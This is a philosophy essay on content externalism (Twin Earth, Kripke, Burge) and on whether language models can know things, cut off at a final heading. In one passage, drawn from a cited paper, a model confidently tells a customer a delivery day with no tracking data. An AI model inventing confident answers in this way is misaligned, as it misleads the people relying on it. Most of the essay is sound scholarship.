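# Content externalism and knowledge attributions to language models: can the causal link be verified?

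## How the world outside a thinker can fix what its thoughts are about

Content externalism is the view that what a thought or word is about depends partly on facts outside the person who thinks or uses it, such as what liquid fills the local rivers or how the neighbours talk. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s with humans in mind, but it has an awkward consequence for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Saying that a model knows that water boils at 100°C implies, among other things, that the model has words or internal states about water. If externalism is right, whether it has them depends on what connects the model to water, and that connection runs mostly through the people who wrote its training text. Suppose two models have identical internal numbers and were trained on identical strings of letters, but people wrote those strings in two different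 environments. The models would give the same answers to every question, yet they might differ in what their answers are about, and so in what they know. Nobody could find any such difference by inspecting or questioning the models. This raises the question of whether anyone can establish that a model has the relation to the world that knowledge requires, and, if not, whether people should stop saying that models know things.

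The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be so, for example that water boils at 100°C. Hopes, fears and sentences have contents too. Reference is the relation between a single word or internal state and the thing in the world it stands for, as "Paris" stands for Paris. The extension of a general word like "rabbit" is the set of things the word is true of, in this case the rabbits. The content of a sentence depends on what its words refer to. If "water" stood for some other liquid, "water boils at 100°C" would say something else, and it might be false.

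A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then combines these lists, layer after layer, using a huge set of stored numbers called its weights. The temporary numbers it computes for a particular input are its activations. The model produces a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. During training, an algorithm goes through an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. Developers then tune the weights further, often using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Many current models also take in images and can run searches, but a model trained on text alone is connected to water only through what somebody wrote.

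### Twin Earth

Putnam gave the argument that made externalism famous in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) and retold it at greater length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). He targeted two assumptions that he thought nobody had challenged. The first is that knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that meaning determines extension, so that two words with the same meaning must be true of the same things. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must be using a word for the same things. Putnam countered with a story in which two people are in the same psychological state but use a word for different things.

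Somewhere in the galaxy there is a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. Some of the people there even speak English. But the liquid in their lakes and seas is not H₂O. It is a compound with a very long formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, and at normal temperatures and pressures it looks, tastes and behaves just like water. The year is 1750, so nobody on either planet has the chemistry to tell the two apart. Oscar₁ lives on Earth. Oscar₂, his exact double, lives on Twin Earth, has the same feelings, runs through the same interior monologue, and would say all the same things about what he calls "water". The argument then goes:

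1. Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ are in the same psychological state.
2. Oscar₁'s word "water" is true of H₂O and not of XYZ. Oscar₂'s is true of XYZ and not of H₂O.
3. So a speaker's psychological state does not by itself fix the extension of the speaker's word.
4. So nothing that deserves the name "meaning" can satisfy both assumptions.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which someone could reject by saying that in 1750 "water" was true of any clear, drinkable liquid of that general sort, and that its extension shrank once chemists studied water. Putnam replies that a person might explain the word by pointing at a glass and saying that this liquid is called water. The explanation presupposes that the liquid in the glass is the same as most of what the speaker and the neighbours have been calling "water", so it fails if the glass contains gin. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends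 on important physical properties, which may take any amount of science to discover. An English speaker in 1750 who came across XYZ would therefore have been wrong to call it "water", even though nobody alive then could have detected the mistake.

Putnam also writes this out in terms of possible worlds, that is, complete ways things might have been. On the account he accepts, for every world W and every x in W:

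*x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff we point to in the actual world.*

On the account he rejects, the last phrase becomes "the stuff we point to in W". Water would then be H₂O in one world and XYZ in another, while the word "water" kept a constant, world-relative meaning. Much of the later debate is about whether speakers somehow grasp both formulas.

Putnam resolves the conflict by giving up the idea that meanings are in the mind. He admits that one could instead say that "water" has one meaning on both planets but two extensions, just as "I" refers to different people when different speakers use it. In reply, he imagines pronunciation on Twin Earth drifting until people there say "quaxel" instead of "water". A change of sound isn't a change of meaning, so on that view "water" and "quaxel" would mean the same thing while being true of different liquids, which he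 finds highly counterintuitive. This argument rests on little more than intuition, and someone who thinks there are two kinds of meaning can accept it for one kind without accepting it for the other.

So far this concerns words, and Putnam even described the two Oscars as duplicates in their thoughts. Tyler Burge, in *Other Bodies* (1982), argued that their thoughts differ too. He supposes that an earthling, Adam, hopes there is some water within twenty miles. Adam's double hopes instead for the other liquid, which Burge calls twater. It is hard to see how the double could have acquired a thought about water, since he has never encountered any or met anyone who has, and no word in his language translates ours. Besides, if his thoughts were about water, many of his everyday beliefs would be false, although he formed them as sensibly as Adam formed his. In another of Burge's examples, a prankster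 tells each man that "water lacks oxygen", and each believes it. Adam's belief is false, but his double's is true if we suppose that XYZ contains no oxygen.

People are mostly made of water, so the doubles can't really be molecule-for-molecule alike. Burge avoids this problem by switching to a substance Adam doesn't swallow, such as aluminium.

### Elms and beeches

In another example, Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech. His concept of each is the same, presumably some kind of big deciduous tree. Yet when he says "elm" he means elms, and if he points at a beech and calls it an elm, he is wrong. Nothing in his head distinguishes the two. To show that no hidden psychological difference explains what he means, he returns to Twin Earth and supposes that the two words are swapped there. His double is in the same psychological state but means beech by "elm". Putnam concludes that "'meanings'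 just ain't in the head".

Other people can fix what a speaker's word refers to. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour and explains it with gold. Many people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether the metal really is gold. The wearers need the word but not the test, because they can rely on the people who have it. Putnam hypothesises that every linguistic community works like this for at least some of its words, though he allows that "chair" is probably not one of them. The mechanism in the water story is different, because in 1750 there were no experts on water to rely on, and the liquid itself had to fix what the word referred to.

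### Kripke and the chain of uses

In lectures from 1970, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued against the theory that a speaker associates a cluster of properties with a proper name, and that the name refers to whoever has most of them. Many speakers don't have enough properties in mind to single out one person. Someone asked who Richard Feynman is may reply "a physicist or something", which fits thousands of people. Kripke thinks that speaker is still talking about Feynman.

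Worse, the properties can fit the wrong person. Suppose that all someone believes about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and the credit. On the cluster theory, the speaker has been referring to Schmidt all along, because Schmidt fits the description, but Kripke holds that the speaker has been referring to Gödel and has a false belief about him. One of Kripke's real examples is Giuseppe Peano. Most people think of Peano as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers, which Kripke had heard were Dedekind's, but nobody concludes that "Peano" is a name for Dedekind.

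It would be circular to patch the theory by saying that "Gödel" means the man to whom people commonly attribute the theorem. People attribute it to Gödel only if they are already referring to him when they say "Gödel proved it", and the theory was supposed to explain how they do that.

In Kripke's picture, parents name a baby and talk about the child to friends, the friends talk to others, and the name spreads from link to link. A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to that person because the chain leads back there, whether or not the speaker can describe the person or remember where the name came from. The actual chain determines whom the name refers to, even if the speaker is wrong about it. Kripke imagines somebody who picked up "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator and still refers to the orator, even though he misremembers and thinks he got the name from Jones, who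 uses it for a German spy.

Not every causal chain linking a name to a thing makes the name refer to that thing. A causal chain may lead from "Santa Claus" to some historical saint, but children who use the name probably aren't talking about him. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, a chain leads back to the emperor, but the owner is using the name to refer to the aardvark. Kripke adds that whoever receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on, a condition that raises obvious difficulties for machines. He acknowledges that he is offering a better picture of reference, not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

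Kripke's cases do not involve duplicates, but they can be extended to include one. Suppose the speaker who knows nothing about Gödel except the theorem has a double in a community where the use of "Gödel" traces back to the naming of a different baby. Both speakers say the same things and have the same associations. If Kripke is right about names, they are talking about different men.

### The arthritis case

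In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) gives a three-step thought experiment that keeps the physical surroundings the same and changes only how people use a word.

A man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, most of them true. He believes that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that it's better to have than liver cancer. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the idea, and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.

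Burge then imagines the man living a physically identical life. He has the same diseases, hears the same words at the same times, feels the same pains and repeats the same sentences to himself. The only difference is that in this version doctors, dictionary-makers and informed laypeople use "arthritis" for a wider group of rheumatoid ailments, including the kind he has in his thigh.

In this second version, Burge says, the man has no beliefs about arthritis. Nobody around him has a word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see where he would have picked up the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different, true belief about a wider ailment, which writers on the case often call "tharthritis". So the contents of his thoughts differ between the two versions, although everything about him, taken in isolation, is the same. Burge remarks that the man could have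 died just as he told the doctor of his fear, so the correction he would have received plays no part in determining the content of his thoughts.

The controversial step is the first, that a man who is wrong about what arthritis is still has beliefs about arthritis. The way people talk supports it. We would report this patient as thinking he had arthritis in his thigh, and he treats the doctor as contradicting him, not as using the word in another sense. If that is enough, the argument applies to many other words, because people half-understand all sorts of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* quotes Burge as saying that he could have used an artifact term, a colour adjective or an action verb just as well.

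### What exactly follows

Philosophers usually state the common conclusion in terms of "supervenience". Frances Egan, in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, gives a rough definition on which states of type A supervene on states of type B if and only if there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The externalist conclusion is that content does not supervene on internal state, so two thinkers can be exactly alike inside and still differ in what some of their thoughts are about.

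Content externalism is the view that what a thought is about can depend on the world outside the thinker. It goes beyond the claim that surroundings affect what goes on in people's heads, which nobody denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* (2002) compares cancer with a mosquito bite. Radiation can cause cancer, but whether someone has cancer depends only on the state of their body. A mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, so a surgeon's perfect imitation isn't one. Externalists think that thoughts about water are like mosquito bites in this respect.

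Content externalism is weaker than Putnam's slogan suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* discusses Donald Davidson's example of sunburn. A burn is sunburn only if the sun produced it, but it is still on the skin. Similarly, a belief about water can be inside the head even though something outside makes it a belief about water. The arguments for externalism also do not cover every thought. Some logical notions may be exempt, because it is hard to imagine a change of surroundings that would alter what someone means in thinking that something exists.

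Thinkers cannot solve this problem by introspection. Paul Boghossian imagines that someone permanently moves us from Earth to Twin Earth without our noticing. Eventually our word "water" would presumably be about XYZ, though we would have felt no change. Boghossian takes this to threaten the idea that we know our own thoughts without investigation. Burge replies that people can know what they are thinking if the background conditions for thinking it hold, even if they don't know that those conditions hold. But he grants that we could be badly wrong about the conditions. If humans can be wrong in this way, a model's sincere-sounding report that it means H₂O is poor evidence about which liquid is in its causal history.

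### Three relations, not one

The arguments share a conclusion but differ on which relation to the world fixes what a thought is about. A model might stand in one of these relations without the others.

In the 1750 story, contact with a kind of stuff fixes what "water" is about. The word is about H₂O because Oscar and his neighbours have been drinking H₂O, washing in it and pointing at it. The contact may be second-hand. One of Burge's reasons for denying that Adam's double can think about water is that the double has encountered neither the liquid nor anyone who has encountered it. That reason does not exclude people who have only heard about a thing from others.

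For Kripke, a chain of uses links a name to its bearer. A speaker today can refer to Cicero while knowing almost nothing about him, provided the name reached the speaker through the right chain. That chain must have started with someone who had some connection to Cicero himself, but the speaker doesn't need one.

In Burge's arthritis example, what the patient means depends on his belonging to a community whose norms he accepts. He means arthritis because he speaks a language in which "arthritis" means that, and because he lets better-informed speakers correct him. Putnam's elm example is roughly similar, though Putnam's experts matter because they can tell the trees apart, while Burge's doctor is mostly reporting a definition. A causal chain connects a word to its origin, whereas norms concern whose standards govern its use now. A word's current use can therefore differ from its origin, as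 with "Santa Claus", which may have begun as a name for a saint but no longer refer to one.

A model trained on text has no direct contact with water. Its training does connect it causally to a vast number of human uses of the word, but whether it can accept anyone's norms is not yet known. Some theories require more. Fred Dretske tied content to the information that internal states carry about the environment, and Ruth Millikan tied it to the functions those states acquired through evolution or design. Davidson went furthest. He imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp and, by coincidence, producing a perfect physical replica that would talk and act just as he did. He held that the replica would have no thoughts, because it has no history.

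### Doubters

Some philosophers question these verdicts. Peter Unger suggested that XYZ might just be another kind of water, depending on how one fills in the story. Eddy Zemach doubted that people pointing at a lake in 1750 could have singled out H₂O, and accused Putnam of stipulating that they did. In *Other Bodies*, Burge answers that anyone who says this about water must also say it about aluminium and helium, which he finds completely implausible. He may be right, but an opponent could plausibly say it about aluminium in 1750.

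Tim Crane's objection to the arthritis case is harder to answer. The patient's dispositions are the same in both versions of the story, so Crane sees no reason to credit him with different concepts. He thinks the patient has the wider concept, tharthritis, both times, and picks the wrong word for it in the first version. It does not help to reply that the patient backs down when the doctor corrects him, because on Crane's view he would also back down, having learned that he had the word wrong. The choice between the two accounts depends on whether we take people's words at face value when they only half understand them, which we mostly do, though it is not obvious that we have to.

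Boghossian raises a different problem. He imagines Dry Earth, a planet whose people are our internal duplicates but are under the illusion that there is a clear liquid in their lakes and taps. They seem to be thinking *something* when they say "water is wet", yet there is no liquid to fix what they are thinking. Externalists have published replies, but the case is a reason to be cautious about treating contact with the stuff as a condition on all thought.

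Not everyone shares these intuitions. In a 2004 study by Edouard Machery and colleagues, most of the East Asian participants gave answers that favoured the description theory over Kripke's view. Philosophers are also divided. In a 2009 poll, 51.1% of them accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, 20% favoured internalism, and the rest gave other answers. Externalism is still sometimes described as the consensus, as in "We're all externalists now", a remark by the philosopher Sarah Sawyer quoted in the New Statesman (2025).

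### Wide and narrow content

Other internalists accept the verdicts about water and arthritis but try to limit their consequences by distinguishing two kinds of content. Wide content depends on a thinker's environment or history. Internal states alone fix narrow content, so internal duplicates always share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes that the existence of narrow content is controversial. Its defenders say that psychology needs it, because the two Oscars behave alike and a psychologist would want to explain their behaviour in the same way.

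The simplest attempt is to go back to descriptions and write the causal link into them. Perhaps by "Gödel" I mean whoever is at the start of the chain that brought me this name. In a footnote, Kripke credits Robert Nozick with the point that if a correct theory gives the conditions for reference without using the notion of reference, then some description will trivially fit, namely "the thing that meets those conditions". Kripke doubted that anyone had such a theory, and he added that the description would be nothing like the ones Frege and Russell had in mind. The Cicero story rules out the version in which speakers must name their source, since a speaker can get the source wrong, but it doesn't rule out "whatever chain really led to me". Even on that version, two duplicates can share the description and be at the ends of different chains, so the description fixes what they refer to only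 with the help of facts outside them.

Putnam encouraged the suggestion that "water" means something like "the liquid around here". Burge objects that if this were the meaning, an English speaker who flew to Twin Earth and called the local liquid "water" would be right, since "here" would now refer to Twin Earth. Intuitively the traveller would be wrong, because "water", unlike "here", does not change its reference when the speaker moves.

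Two-dimensional semantics, which David Chalmers and Frank Jackson among others have applied to thought, is a more careful way of doing the same job. It separates two things one can do with a possible world. One can suppose that it is the actual world and ask what "water" turns out to stand for. Or one can take the actual world as settled and ask what "water" picks out in some other, merely possible world. With two worlds there are four answers:

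| If the actual lakes contain | "water", used of a world with H₂O lakes, picks out | "water", used of a world with XYZ lakes, picks out |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O | H₂O | nothing |
| XYZ | nothing | XYZ |

Each row is a wide content, the top one Oscar₁'s and the bottom one Oscar₂'s. The diagonal from top left to bottom right is something they share, roughly "the clear drinkable liquid in the lakes, whatever it is". It matches the formula that Putnam rejected as an account of "water". Chalmers claims that the diagonal is narrow and that thinkers have access to it without doing any chemistry. Jerry Fodor had earlier made a similar proposal, that narrow content is a function that takes a context and returns a wide content. On Earth it returns the thought that water is wet, and on Twin Earth the thought that twater is wet. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block replied that such a function isn't true or false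 of anything, and so is hardly content. The diagonal does better against this objection, because it is true in a world just in case the lake liquid there is wet.

Externalists also have a reply to the proposal about the diagonal. The words used to spell it out, like "liquid" and "drinkable", may themselves have wide content, and Burge thinks that even words for observable qualities do. When someone like Putnam uses "elm", the diagonal contains hardly anything except "the tree that experts around here call 'elm'", which still depends on the experts. In a 2018 book, Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne examined the available versions of narrow content and rejected them all. Their argument has critics, and the question is still open.

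The dispute over narrow content may matter less for claims about language models than it seems. Even if narrow content exists and a model has some, people who say that the model knows that water boils at 100°C mean water, the stuff in the kettle, so they are attributing wide content. Twin models would have the same narrow content, but the wide content of each would still depend on where its text came from.

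## What it takes to attribute knowledge to a language model

When a user asks a chatbot for the capital of France, it answers "Paris", and people say that the model knows that Paris is the capital of France. Writers on the subject often run together four different claims about such an answer:

1. The word "Paris" in the model's answer refers to Paris.
2. The model itself refers to Paris when it produces the word.
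3. The model has an internal state that is about Paris.
4. The model knows that Paris is the capital of France.

None of the first three entails the one below it. A school atlas may contain the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". The word "Paris" refers to Paris because the people who wrote the atlas were using the city's ordinary name, but the atlas itself doesn't refer to anything. A model could be like the atlas. Its answers would have their ordinary English meanings, and a reader could learn geography from them, without the model itself referring to Paris.

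If the model does refer to Paris, whether it must also have an internal state about Paris depends on what referring requires. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe Steffen Koch's undemanding view that a model can refer with a name even if it has no mental states, because its design makes it continue the name's existing use. On this view, a model that merely copied "Paris" from the question into its answer might refer to the city. Theories of internal content usually require more, namely that a state carries information about the thing and that the system uses this information. Some philosophers would object that nobody can refer to a city without having it in mind. They would have to find the internal state before they could say that the model refers, so they couldn't use the reference as evidence for the state.

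Having a state about Paris isn't enough for knowledge. A model processing the question "Is Paris the capital of Italy?" may have a state about Paris without treating any answer as true. Another might treat it as true that Paris is the capital of Italy, and so be mistaken about Paris.

### The parts of a knowledge claim

The traditional analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets it out, has three conditions. Someone knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true, they believe that *p*, and they are justified in believing it. For models it is worth dividing the belief condition in two, because a model might have a state with the right content without believing anything. Justification is also only one candidate for what separates knowledge from a lucky true belief. So "M knows that *p*" comes to this:

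- **Content:** M has a state whose content is *p*.
- **Attitude:** M believes *p*, or is in a state close enough to believing it.
- **Truth:** *p* is true.
- **Knowledge-making relation:** something connects M's belief with the fact, so that M isn't right by luck.

The attitude condition is already difficult. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg", and it's hard to say what such a model believes. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should track the truth, cohere with other such states, be readable by the same method across topics, and guide the model's output. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever require much less. They say people are right to describe models as answering questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs. A high probability for the token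 "Paris" doesn't establish that the model has a belief, since a probability for a string of letters is not obviously a degree of confidence in what the string means.

Some philosophers would drop the attitude condition. Colin Radford imagined Albert, who is asked about English history and answers most of the questions correctly. Albert gives the right year for Queen Elizabeth's death but thinks he is only guessing. Radford thought that Albert knows the year without believing it. Others reply that Albert tacitly believes it, or that he doesn't know it.

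"Know" may also have an everyday sense that requires only true belief. John Hawthorne's example is a teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria and counts those who answer "Vienna". Much casual talk about what models know probably uses the word in this sense. But counting the answer "Vienna" as knowledge still requires assuming that whoever gives it means Vienna, so the content condition remains even when the knowledge condition is weakened.

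### A lucky answer

*The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on how training rewards confident-sounding answers, gives the example of a model that tells a customer "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to any tracking data. Suppose the package does arrive on Tuesday. The customer's message singled out the package, so we can grant that the answer is about it. Even if the model also believes its answer, it didn't know when the package would arrive.

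Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief but lacks knowledge. In one of them, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, having picked Barcelona at random. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but Brown's whereabouts played no part in how he formed it. *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (Goldman, 1967) responds to such cases by proposing that knowledge also requires a causal connection between the fact and the belief.

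In another of Goldman's examples, a man sees solidified lava and concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the lava came from the eruption, he knows that the mountain erupted. If someone removed all the original lava and, a century later, someone else scattered new lava to make it look as if a volcano had been there, he doesn't know, although his belief is still true. Goldman did not require the fact to be a cause of the belief in every case, since that would rule out knowledge of the future. He also limited the theory to empirical facts, so it does not cover mathematics.

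The theory allows knowledge from testimony, the case that matters most for models. A witness sees that something is so, believes it and says it. A listener hears this, infers that the witness believes it, and concludes from the witness's belief that it is so. Goldman required the listener to get the important links right. Suppose a newspaper misprints a true report so that it states the opposite, and a reader overlooks the word "not" and so forms a true belief. An unbroken causal chain leads from the fact to the reader's belief, but the reader doesn't have knowledge.

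A causal chain of this sort runs from the fact that Paris is the capital of France, through people who wrote about it, to the model's weights. It is much less clear that anything in the model corresponds to inferring that somebody asserted this and was probably right. So on Goldman's 1967 theory, a model could fail to know that its answer is true even with an excellent causal chain behind it.

In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) dropped his requirement that a belief be causally linked to the fact. He required instead that a reliable mechanism produce the belief, roughly one that tends to produce true beliefs. A well-known case from that period shows why a causal link isn't enough. Henry drives through a county full of barn façades that look real from the road, and happens to look at the only real barn. The barn causes his belief that there is a barn there, but most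 people who think about the case say he doesn't know it, because he would have believed the same of any of the fakes.

Ernest Sosa's safety condition captures this more directly. A belief is safe if it would not be false were the person to hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge* point out that if only the actual situation counts, every true belief is safe. The condition therefore has to cover other situations that could easily have come about, including one in which Henry is looking at a façade.

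The package answer fails all three tests. The package's journey had no influence on the answer, a mechanism that makes up delivery days is usually wrong, and the van could easily have been a day late. The answer "Paris" does much better, but it raises some complications. The same network produced both answers, so anyone applying the reliability test must decide whether recalling capitals and inventing delivery days count as one mechanism or two. A related condition, sensitivity, requires that the believer would not hold the belief if it were false. If France had moved its capital to Lyon in 1950, the training text would have reflected the move and the model would presumably answer "Lyon". But if France moves it next week, a model with fixed weights and no search tool will keep answering "Paris".

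These proposals concern the relation that makes a belief knowledge, which holds between a belief and a fact. The relation that fixes content holds between a word or state and a thing, and it must hold even when a belief is false. Burge's patient is wrong about his thigh, but his belief is still about arthritis. The two relations are easy to confuse in language models because the same training text might both link the model to Paris and pass on the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Replacing Goldman's causal link with reliability removes a causal requirement on knowledge but leaves the externalists' causal requirement on content in place.

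Confusingly, philosophers also use "externalism" for the view that justification can depend on things outside the believer, such as whether a mechanism is in fact reliable. Someone could accept either this view or content externalism and reject the other.

### Five definitions and a survey

Computer scientists have mostly used "knowledge" loosely. In a common test, a model counts as knowing a fact if it fills in a blank correctly. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) tried to be more precise. They took five definitions from philosophy and turned each into a condition on models. They also asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate the definitions from 1 to 5. The table counts ratings of 4 or 5 as agreement and 1 or 2 as disagreement.

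| Definition | A model knows *p* if and only if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true, and the model believes *p* and all that follows from it, and nothing that implies its opposite | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | *p* is true, and the model believes it with some justification | 47% agree, 33.9% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge as basic | the model's "knowledge bank" includes *p* | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
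| Virtue | *p* is true, and the model believes it purely out of truthfulness | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Prediction | the model probably has true belief, in the sense above, about *p* and its relevant consequences | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

Of the 105 people who replied, 50.4% called themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things now, 11% of the philosophers answered yes and 54% no, while 34% of the computer scientists answered yes and 31% no. When asked whether models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers answered yes and 33% no, while 55% of the computer scientists answered yes and 21% no. The respondents were volunteers, many from mailing lists, and they answered in 2024, so the figures are a rough guide to opinion then.

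Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses lay eggs. These answers contradict each other, so on the true-belief definition the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this on the prediction definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right most of the time, and on the justification definition, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals.

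Some of the definitions are odd even when applied to people. Read strictly, the true-belief definition would mean that people know almost nothing, because nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. The paper also credits the justification definition to Robert Nozick, who is much better known for defending sensitivity.

All five definitions take *p* as given. None includes a condition on what makes the model's state a belief that platypuses are mammals, rather than a belief about other animals or about nothing. The researchers read *p* off the English sentence. If content externalism is right, all five definitions depend on it at this step. The virtue definition has a further external element, because Fierro and colleagues connect it with reliability, but that element concerns justification, not content.

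### Tacit and instrumental knowledge

Céline Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a more modest attribution. Budding argues that models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that Martin Davies defined in 1990. This is knowledge that nobody could simply read off the system, but that still causes its behaviour. Davies set three constraints, which Budding explains with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

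- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must stand for something. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "Paris" do.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that involve the same fact must go through a common internal cause. One part of the network should handle all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would fail.
- **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs must share some property that sends them to the common cause.

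Davies thought neural networks fail the syntactic constraint because they represent a word a little differently in each context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee". Budding weakens the constraint to require only that similar inputs have nearby representations, and language models meet this weaker version.

For causal systematicity, Budding relies on experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues from 2022. They changed some weights in the middle layers of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave the new location for paraphrased prompts as well, and most unrelated answers didn't change. This is roughly what one would expect if all the Eiffel Tower answers had a single internal cause. The evidence isn't conclusive, and Budding calls it preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to generalise or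 affected other facts, and Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other layers worked about as well, so the experiments may not have found where the model stores the fact.

Tacit knowledge is weaker than the knowledge attributed in "M knows that *p*", because none of the three constraints requires truth. A model that researchers have edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome could satisfy them as well as it did before. Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge supports any stronger attribution of knowledge. The causal constraint concerns only what happens inside the network, so two internally identical networks would have the same internal cause for their Eiffel Tower answers even if the towers were on different planets. The semantic description does involve the outside world, but Budding says only that the words refer "in a conventional sense" and points to Dretske and Millikan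 for more.

In *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024), Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul grant language models instrumental knowledge, which a model gains by using next-word generation as an instrument. They contrast this with worldly knowledge, the ordinary kind that people have, and connect worldly knowledge with structured internal models of the world. A language model could recover more or less worldly knowledge, depending on how much of that structure its task leads it to build.

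If instrumental knowledge is being good at a range of tasks with words, it hardly depends on externalism, and internal duplicates would share it. Worldly knowledge depends on externalism more. Millière and Buckner, building on Yildirim and Paul, define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of a system's environment and affects the system's behaviour. But structure alone doesn't determine which environment is represented. A street plan of Paris would fit a perfect copy of Paris equally well, so something else, such as who drew it and where, must make it a plan of Paris rather than the copy.

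### The twin models

The Twin Earth story carries over to language models as follows.

1. As in Putnam's story, people on Earth use "water" for H₂O and people on Twin Earth use it for XYZ.
2. On each planet, somebody collects everything that people wrote before 1750. The two collections match letter for letter. (With modern text they wouldn't, because chemists on the two planets would have written different formulas.)
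3. Engineers on each planet train a model on their collection, using the same architecture, starting weights, order of documents and arithmetic. Training works only on the letters, so the liquids can make no further difference, and the two models end up with identical weights.
4. Given the same prompts and the same random choices of token, the models produce the same answers. Their activations match as well, so any test of their insides gives the same result for both.
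5. If externalism is right, and models can take over content from the text they learn from, the Earth model has states about H₂O and its twin has states about XYZ.
6. The Earth model may therefore know that water puts out fires. Its twin can't know this, because it has no states about water. At best it knows that twater puts out fires.

The assumption that models inherit content from text is the most doubtful part. If they don't, and text is their only link to the world, then neither twin has states about any liquid, so the twins no longer differ and neither knows anything about water.

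The Twin Earth argument also works with much smaller, more realistic differences. The 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* included an entry on Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, a photographer its editors had made up. Suppose a model learns her name from that entry alone. If she had been real and the entry accurate, the text could have been exactly the same, and so could the model's weights. But the name would then have traced back to a real photographer instead of to the editors' invention.

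Knowledge always depends on something outside the knower, because it requires truth, and people deal with this by checking their beliefs. But they can check a belief only if they know what it is about. Someone who wants to check the Earth model's claim about "water" goes to a lake on Earth, which is the right lake only if the model's states are about the liquid there, and the model's weights and answers don't show whether they are.

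### The causal-relation problem

The twins lead to a general difficulty, which can be called the causal-relation problem. It is the problem of showing that a model stands in the relation to the world that an externalist attribution of content or knowledge requires. Stated for the running example, the argument is:

1. Anyone who says that a model knows that water boils at 100°C attributes wide content to it.
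2. The model has this wide content only if it stands in the right external relation to water.
3. The model's weights and answers could be the same whether or not it stands in that relation.
4. So its weights and answers cannot establish by themselves that it does.
5. So they cannot establish by themselves that the model knows that water boils at 100°C.

Someone could resist the premise about wide content by attributing less to the model. *The Polite Liar* does this by treating a model's output as a knowledge claim, whose evidence people can assess without attributing mental states to the model. This avoids questions about beliefs, but an assessor still has to know what the output is a claim about, so the same problem arises for the model's words. Attributing only instrumental knowledge avoids the problem more completely, but then we can no longer say that the model knows anything about water.

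The premise about the external relation is content externalism applied to models. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who hold that meaning comes from how concepts relate to one another, would probably reject it. One twin's states relate to one another exactly as the other twin's do, so on that view both twins' states should have the same meanings.

The premise about weights and answers requires only that twins be possible, however unlikely. It would be equally true of people, since a complete scan of Oscar's brain would not show which liquid he was thinking about. His neighbours can still tell, because they know where he lives and whom he learned to talk from. The argument allows the same sort of evidence about models, such as records of who wrote the training text and where. Whether anyone needs such evidence before attributing knowledge is a further question. The argument is also compatible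 with models having knowledge. The Earth model may well know that water puts out fires, even though nobody could tell this from its weights and answers alone.

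## Whether a model's words inherit reference from its training text

The twin models can differ in content only if a model inherits content from its training text. Such inheritance is easiest to look for in the words a model produces, since they might refer to things, as the words in an atlas do, even if the model has no internal states about those things. Sceptics doubt that even the words inherit reference, because a model trained on text receives only strings of symbols.

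### The octopus on the cable

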